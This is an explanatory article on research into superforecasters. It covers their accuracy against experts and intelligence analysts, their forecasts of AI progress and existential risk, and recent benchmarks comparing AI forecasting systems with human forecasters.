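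*What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) examined what the elite teams added by comparing people who had narrowly qualified for one with people who had narrowly missed out. The two groups had almost the same first-year scores, so who qualified was close to random. The researchers counted everyone invited, including those who declined, so that the keenness of those who accepted would not distort the result. An invitation improved second-year accuracy by 0.265 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.035. That improvement is about half the gap between the forecasters who were best and worst early on.

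This is good evidence that joining an elite team made people more accurate, but it does not isolate the effect of teamwork. All the elite teams received training, and their members also gained skilled teammates and a flattering title. Many of the people who just missed out kept working alone or without training. The estimate applies only to people near the cut-off, and the very best forecasters may have gained more or less than they did.

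Horowitz and colleagues analysed the teams' online discussions and found that the more accurate teams cooperated more and reasoned more explicitly about probabilities. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, members of elite teams were also more likely to share relevant news and ask each other questions.

The superforecasters' advantage seems to have outlasted the tournament. *Superforecasters: A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021), a paper from the project's successor company, Good Judgment, compares them with users of the company's public forecasting site. The superforecasters were about as accurate 30 days before a question resolved as the public users were just before it did. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in this result. The comparison also, again, doesn't separate the effects of selection, experience and effort.

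### Effort and frequent updating

Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with about 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Multiplying by the number of questions each answered gives roughly 740 forecasts a year per superforecaster and 100 per ordinary team member. An answer in the online discussion *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?* calls this the biggest difference between top forecasters and everyone else.

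Mellers, Stone and colleagues measured how closely accuracy was related to traits and habits among 743 volunteers who took part in both of the first two years. They left the superforecasters out. In the table, a correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Trait or habit | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
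| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Abstract reasoning | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Active open-mindedness | 0.10 |
| Describing oneself as a fox | 0.09 |

Updating ranks first among the predictors of accuracy partly because IARPA's daily scoring rewarded people who followed the news and revised quickly. When Mellers, Stone and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating disappeared, while ability, knowledge, training and teamwork still mattered. Frequent updaters' first forecasts were no better than those of other people with similar ability and training, and their advantage came from later revisions.

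Whether this should count as good judgment depends on what the forecast is for. Prompt revisions help an intelligence agency that watches a crisis for months much more than a government that must decide today on the basis of one forecast about next year. But updating can't fully explain the superforecasters' lead, because they were already well ahead in the first week, before most revisions could have taken place.

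Sensible updating can also produce a poor score. In September 2011, IARPA asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as weeks passed without such an incident. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the 0 to 2 scale, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31. The less diligent forecasters did better on this question, but lowering the probability as time ran out was still the right policy.

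### Testing the foxes again

In the 2005 study, style of thinking separated good forecasters from bad ones better than anything else Tetlock measured about them, but in the tournament it hardly mattered. Fox-like thinking had a correlation of 0.09 with accuracy, which was in the expected direction but accounts for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. Mellers, Stone and colleagues did not count this correlation as statistically significant, though they did count the correlation of 0.10 for active open-mindedness, the willingness to look for evidence against one's own views. The two correlations are too similar to show that one trait matters and the other doesn't.

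The retest was weaker than the original test. Tetlock had given his experts a questionnaire about how they reasoned, whereas the tournament's volunteers read a short description of foxes and hedgehogs and rated which they resembled on a scale from 1 to 5. People may not know which they resemble, or may choose the one they like better. The published summary table also gives scores as high as 6, which are impossible on that scale.

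The volunteers were also more alike than the experts had been. They averaged 5.91 out of 7 for open-mindedness, and a trait that nearly everyone shares can explain little of the difference between them. They also seldom had to make long-range forecasts in their own fields, the kind on which hedgehogs had done worst. The retest therefore doesn't refute the earlier finding, but it gives little reason to pick forecasters by asking whether they are foxes, and a short forecasting trial works much better.

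### The comparison with intelligence analysts

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secret information. It comes from a newspaper column, *More Chatter Than Needed* (Ignatius, 2013). According to an essay published by the U.S. Naval Institute, the column reported that the top forecasters did about 30% better than the average analyst. Ignatius relied on leaked results, and much of the information about the analysts' side of the comparison remains classified.

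Later writers usually cite an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues instead. It compares the Good Judgment Project's forecasts with those of a prediction market for intelligence analysts, using questions from August 2013 to May 2014. The paper cannot be the original source of the claim, because Ignatius published his column six months before that period ended. The project's most accurate method beat the analysts' market, with a Brier score 34.7% lower.

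But Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, show that the winning method drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters, so this was not a comparison of superforecasters with analysts. A representative of Good Judgment confirmed to them that the study had no group made up only of superforecasters. Mellers and her co-authors had themselves helped to spread the mistake by describing the result as a victory for superforecasters in a 2017 article.

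The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. Good Judgment's winning method weighted people by their records and extremized the result, while the analysts had only a market, probably with too few traders to work well. When Good Judgment's volunteers used a market, they did about as well as the analysts. The simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Goldstein and colleagues also picked the winning method after seeing the results, though several other methods came within 2% of it.

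Leech and Yagudin infer that much of the 30% gap came from the method of combining forecasts, and that analysts might have closed it with a better method. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it on the analysts' forecasts. Atanasov (2023) cites later research in which forecasters' skill mattered more than how researchers collected or combined their forecasts, so a better method of combining them might not have been enough.

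Even a fair comparison with this market would not have shown whether superforecasters beat experts, because analysts specialise and may have traded on questions outside their fields. Someone who studies the Horn of Africa, for example, may have traded on the price of the rouble. Leech and Yagudin found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. It was unpublished, and the forecasters were about 3% better.

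Analysts can also be well calibrated in their ordinary work. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) scored 2,013 forecasts from intelligence reports, after converting words such as "likely" into numbers. The forecasts had very good calibration and discrimination, and erred towards underconfidence. The tournament used different questions, so these scores can't show who would win a direct contest, but they do show that the overconfident experts of the 2005 study are not representative of intelligence analysts.

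The tournament has had little effect on how American intelligence agencies work. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) found that the agencies hardly used crowd forecasting in their reports, although they had paid for the research that showed it could work.

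## Superforecasters and the forecasting of AI risk, 2015 to 2026

American intelligence agencies made little use of the tournament's methods, but people worried about the risks of AI adopted them. Many of these people belonged to the rationalist community, which grew up around the website Less Wrong, or to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

Scott Alexander, a prominent rationalist blogger, reviewed *Superforecasting* on Slate Star Codex. He already published numerical predictions of his own, and he recognised most of the book's advice from essays on Less Wrong and from the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. He thought that readers who knew this material would learn little from the book, but that it would be useful to them as evidence that the methods worked and as something "high-status and official-looking" to show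 to sceptics.

The review uses the chance of a war between the two Koreas to show how superforecasters start from base rates. The two countries had not fought for about 50 years, so the chance of war in any decade should be no more than about 20%. A forecaster might then lower it to 15% because North Korea has fewer allies than it used to. Finding a base rate is harder for an AI catastrophe because there are no past cases to count.

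Metaculus, a forecasting website that opened in 2015, made it normal for forecasters to keep scored records. Anyone can answer its questions, many of which are about AI, and the site scores the forecasts when the questions resolve. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes tests that measure AI systems against the site's hand-picked team of human Pro Forecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Tetlock, gives track records even more weight. It regularly puts the same questions to AI specialists and superforecasters and publishes their answers side by side. Others now cite both groups too. On whether AI could soon compress six years of AI progress into two, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for governments, gives median estimates of 20% from AI forecasting experts and 8% from superforecasters. The comparison assumes that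 a good record on mostly political questions qualifies someone to forecast AI.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In March 2022, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risks, because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find short-term events that indicate how the long term will go. That June the institute began a tournament meant to overcome these problems. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI and the rest in nuclear weapons, biological risks, climate change or existential risk in general.

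Participants answered 59 questions, first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. They could win prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy. For questions that would not resolve for decades, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economics paper that draws on the results, reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

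The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The first two rows come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the last row, the experts are only the AI specialists.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
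| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction through AI was about five times their estimate for nuclear war and 38 times their estimate for engineered diseases. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Participants hardly changed their minds after four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, since nobody would be around to confront them if a forecast for 2100 proved wrong. As support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that the danger is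 some way off.

The format may have been partly to blame. Some participants complained afterwards that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions and that many people put in little effort. One superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most said many of the others saw recent progress as another round of hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

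The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out. People already alarmed about AI may have been the most likely to sign up and stay, so the experts' 3% estimate may be higher than a typical AI researcher's.

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 sceptics of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried domain experts spend eight weeks investigating their disagreement. The sceptics finished with a median probability of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the worried experts finished with 20%. The two groups were much closer, at 30% and 40%, on whether AI would severely harm humanity at some point in the next thousand years.

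### The first questions to resolve

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had resolved. Four concerned AI systems' results on tests: MATH, which consists of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects; QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

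| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four would be the product of their probabilities, about 3 in 100,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 2 in 1,000 on the experts'. The results would then have been about 65 times more likely on the experts' figures, which would be very strong evidence in the experts' favour.

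But the results were far from independent. The same advances in language models drove all four, so anyone who underestimated those advances was likely to be wrong about all four. In the extreme case, any progress fast enough to win Olympiad gold would also have produced the other three results. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the gold medal, 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts, and the ratio between them would fall from 65 to less than 4. The truth is probably closer to this case than to independence. The experts did better, but on what was nearly a single question, and they too gave each of the four results a probability below 50%.

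Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Superforecasters were also closer on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. They had expected less change than the experts did in both climate technology and AI, which made them more accurate about climate technology but less accurate about AI.

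The groups of participants were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public was much less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules, although the no-change rule would have missed all four AI results. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

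### Forecasts of AI since 2025

The four AI results would matter less if forecasters had since corrected their mistake. Researchers can check this using the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that LEAP surveys the same experts repeatedly to track how each person's beliefs change. LEAP also surveys superforecasters and members of the public.

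The LEAP panel's forecasts of AI progress have also been too low, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again well above average, and AI reached 53% a year early.

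Most of the panel expected that by the end of 2026 AI agents would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours. Agents could do this by April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and that AI experts did better but were still too slow. He had argued publicly that AI might soon match human abilities, and he compares a handful of prominent measures rather than scoring every question. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output, and Todd's own median forecast for revenue may prove too high. The misses also share a cause, which was uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster AI progress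 of 2024 would last. Because of that uncertainty, Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Even so, this was a second miss in the same direction, and these forecasters had already seen ChatGPT and several years of surprising results. It is better evidence of a bias than the four results from the 2022 tournament alone.

AI specialists have made large errors too. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers. Their median estimate was that it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems in September 2026.

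### Can anyone check a forecast of 0.38%?

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within a year and had a fair chance of going either way. It is unclear whether that reputation justifies trusting their estimate of a 0.38% chance of human extinction over most of a century.

One reason to trust superforecasters on AI risk is that nobody else has a better record. AI experts have no scored history of forecasting extinctions either, and knowing how language models work does not qualify someone to judge whether humanity could survive a conflict with AI. Survival would depend partly on war, politics and how governments respond to danger, which are closer to what superforecasters usually forecast. In Tetlock's 2005 study, people who did better on short-range questions also tended to do better on long-range questions and on questions outside their own fields.

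Sceptics can answer that AI progress is the subject on which superforecasters have recently done worst, but it is unclear how much this should raise their estimates of risk. In a survey at the end of the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance that by 2070 AI would be able to replace human labour cheaply or would transform the economy to a comparable degree. When asked to assume that such AI would arrive by then, they raised their estimate of extinction from AI from 0.225% to about 1%. Superforecasters could therefore admit that they had been badly wrong about the speed of progress and still, without contradicting themselves, give a lower figure than the experts' 3%. Most of the disagreement is about what very capable AI would do, and test scores provide little evidence about that.

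The tournament's results don't show who is more credible. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. This is evidence against claims that better forecasters are either more or less worried, but it is weak evidence, because 38 questions measure accuracy only roughly, which can hide a real correlation. Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with a strong record, has put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, provided that no other catastrophe comes first. Takeover is a broader outcome than extinction, but the estimate shows that skilled forecasters don't always consider AI risk very low.

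Very small probabilities are also hard to test, even in principle. Suppose a disaster has a 3% chance of happening in each of 100 independent cases. The chance that it never happens is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the true figure is 0.4%, that chance is about 67%. A hundred cases without a disaster would therefore be fairly good evidence for the lower figure. With 38 cases, the chances would be 31% and 86%, so the evidence would be much weaker. Telling 3% from 0.4% takes on the order of a hundred resolved cases, and nobody would be alive to score a forecast after human extinction.

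Ordinary accuracy scores differ little between a forecaster who gives a rare event a 0.4% chance and one who gives it 3%. If the true chance is 3%, the first forecaster will on average score only 0.0007 worse on the 0 to 1 Brier scale. Someone could be wrong by a factor of seven about every rare event and still have an excellent record.

How a question is asked can matter far more than that. When the institute surveyed the public about the chance of human extinction, the median answer was 5% among people asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million among people asked for odds and given examples of very unlikely events. Superforecasters and experts are more used to small probabilities and were probably less affected, but the institute did not run the same experiment on them.

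Researchers could test forecasters on many rare events that have happened before, such as bank failures or coups in stable countries. Good calibration on these would be a reason to take a superforecaster's estimate of 0.4% more seriously. But the skill might not carry over to an event with no precedent, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge limits on how well skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events.

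### AI systems against superforecasters

Superforecasters have become the standard for judging AI forecasting systems. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The leading system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the one between their scores would arise by chance about 41% of the time. The figure for Google DeepMind's entry was 14%. The institute describes parity as "likely" partly because failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none.

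ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. Some are generated automatically from data series such as share prices, and AI systems had matched superforecasters on these by May. The others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and more often require judgment about one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters on those too.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating. The company has a commercial stake in the argument, but it is supported on this point by the 2011 to 2015 tournament, where people forecast better in teams and gained a lot from frequent updating. The benchmark therefore probably understates what superforecasters can do at their best. The institute accepts that the 2024 baseline is ageing and planned a new round with superforecasters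 for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices that ForecastBench shows them. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the benchmark's market questions, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore rank very high by repeating the price, and its forecasts would be useful but would not show independent judgment.

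Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports the LEAP panel's answers, which the institute published in February 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Some superforecasters chose an early date because they thought the benchmark's design favoured AI.

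Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by having its Pro Forecasters (Pros) answer new questions each season alongside AI bots. The Pros are not necessarily Good Judgment superforecasters, but Metaculus picks them for a similar purpose. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The Pros had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In the summer, four of the Pros outscored every individual bot.

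Bots also held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition, in August 2026. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such standings to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. He is a forecaster who works with one of the companies that build the bots, and a year earlier he had written that AI could not compete with the best people. He now thinks speed matters more than he had assumed, because an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

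The AI systems that have caught up with the best human forecasters seem to share their tendency to underestimate AI progress. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that leading human and AI forecasters have done so every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of the year. Events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, and some of the researchers Alexander spoke to doubt that there is anything to explain.
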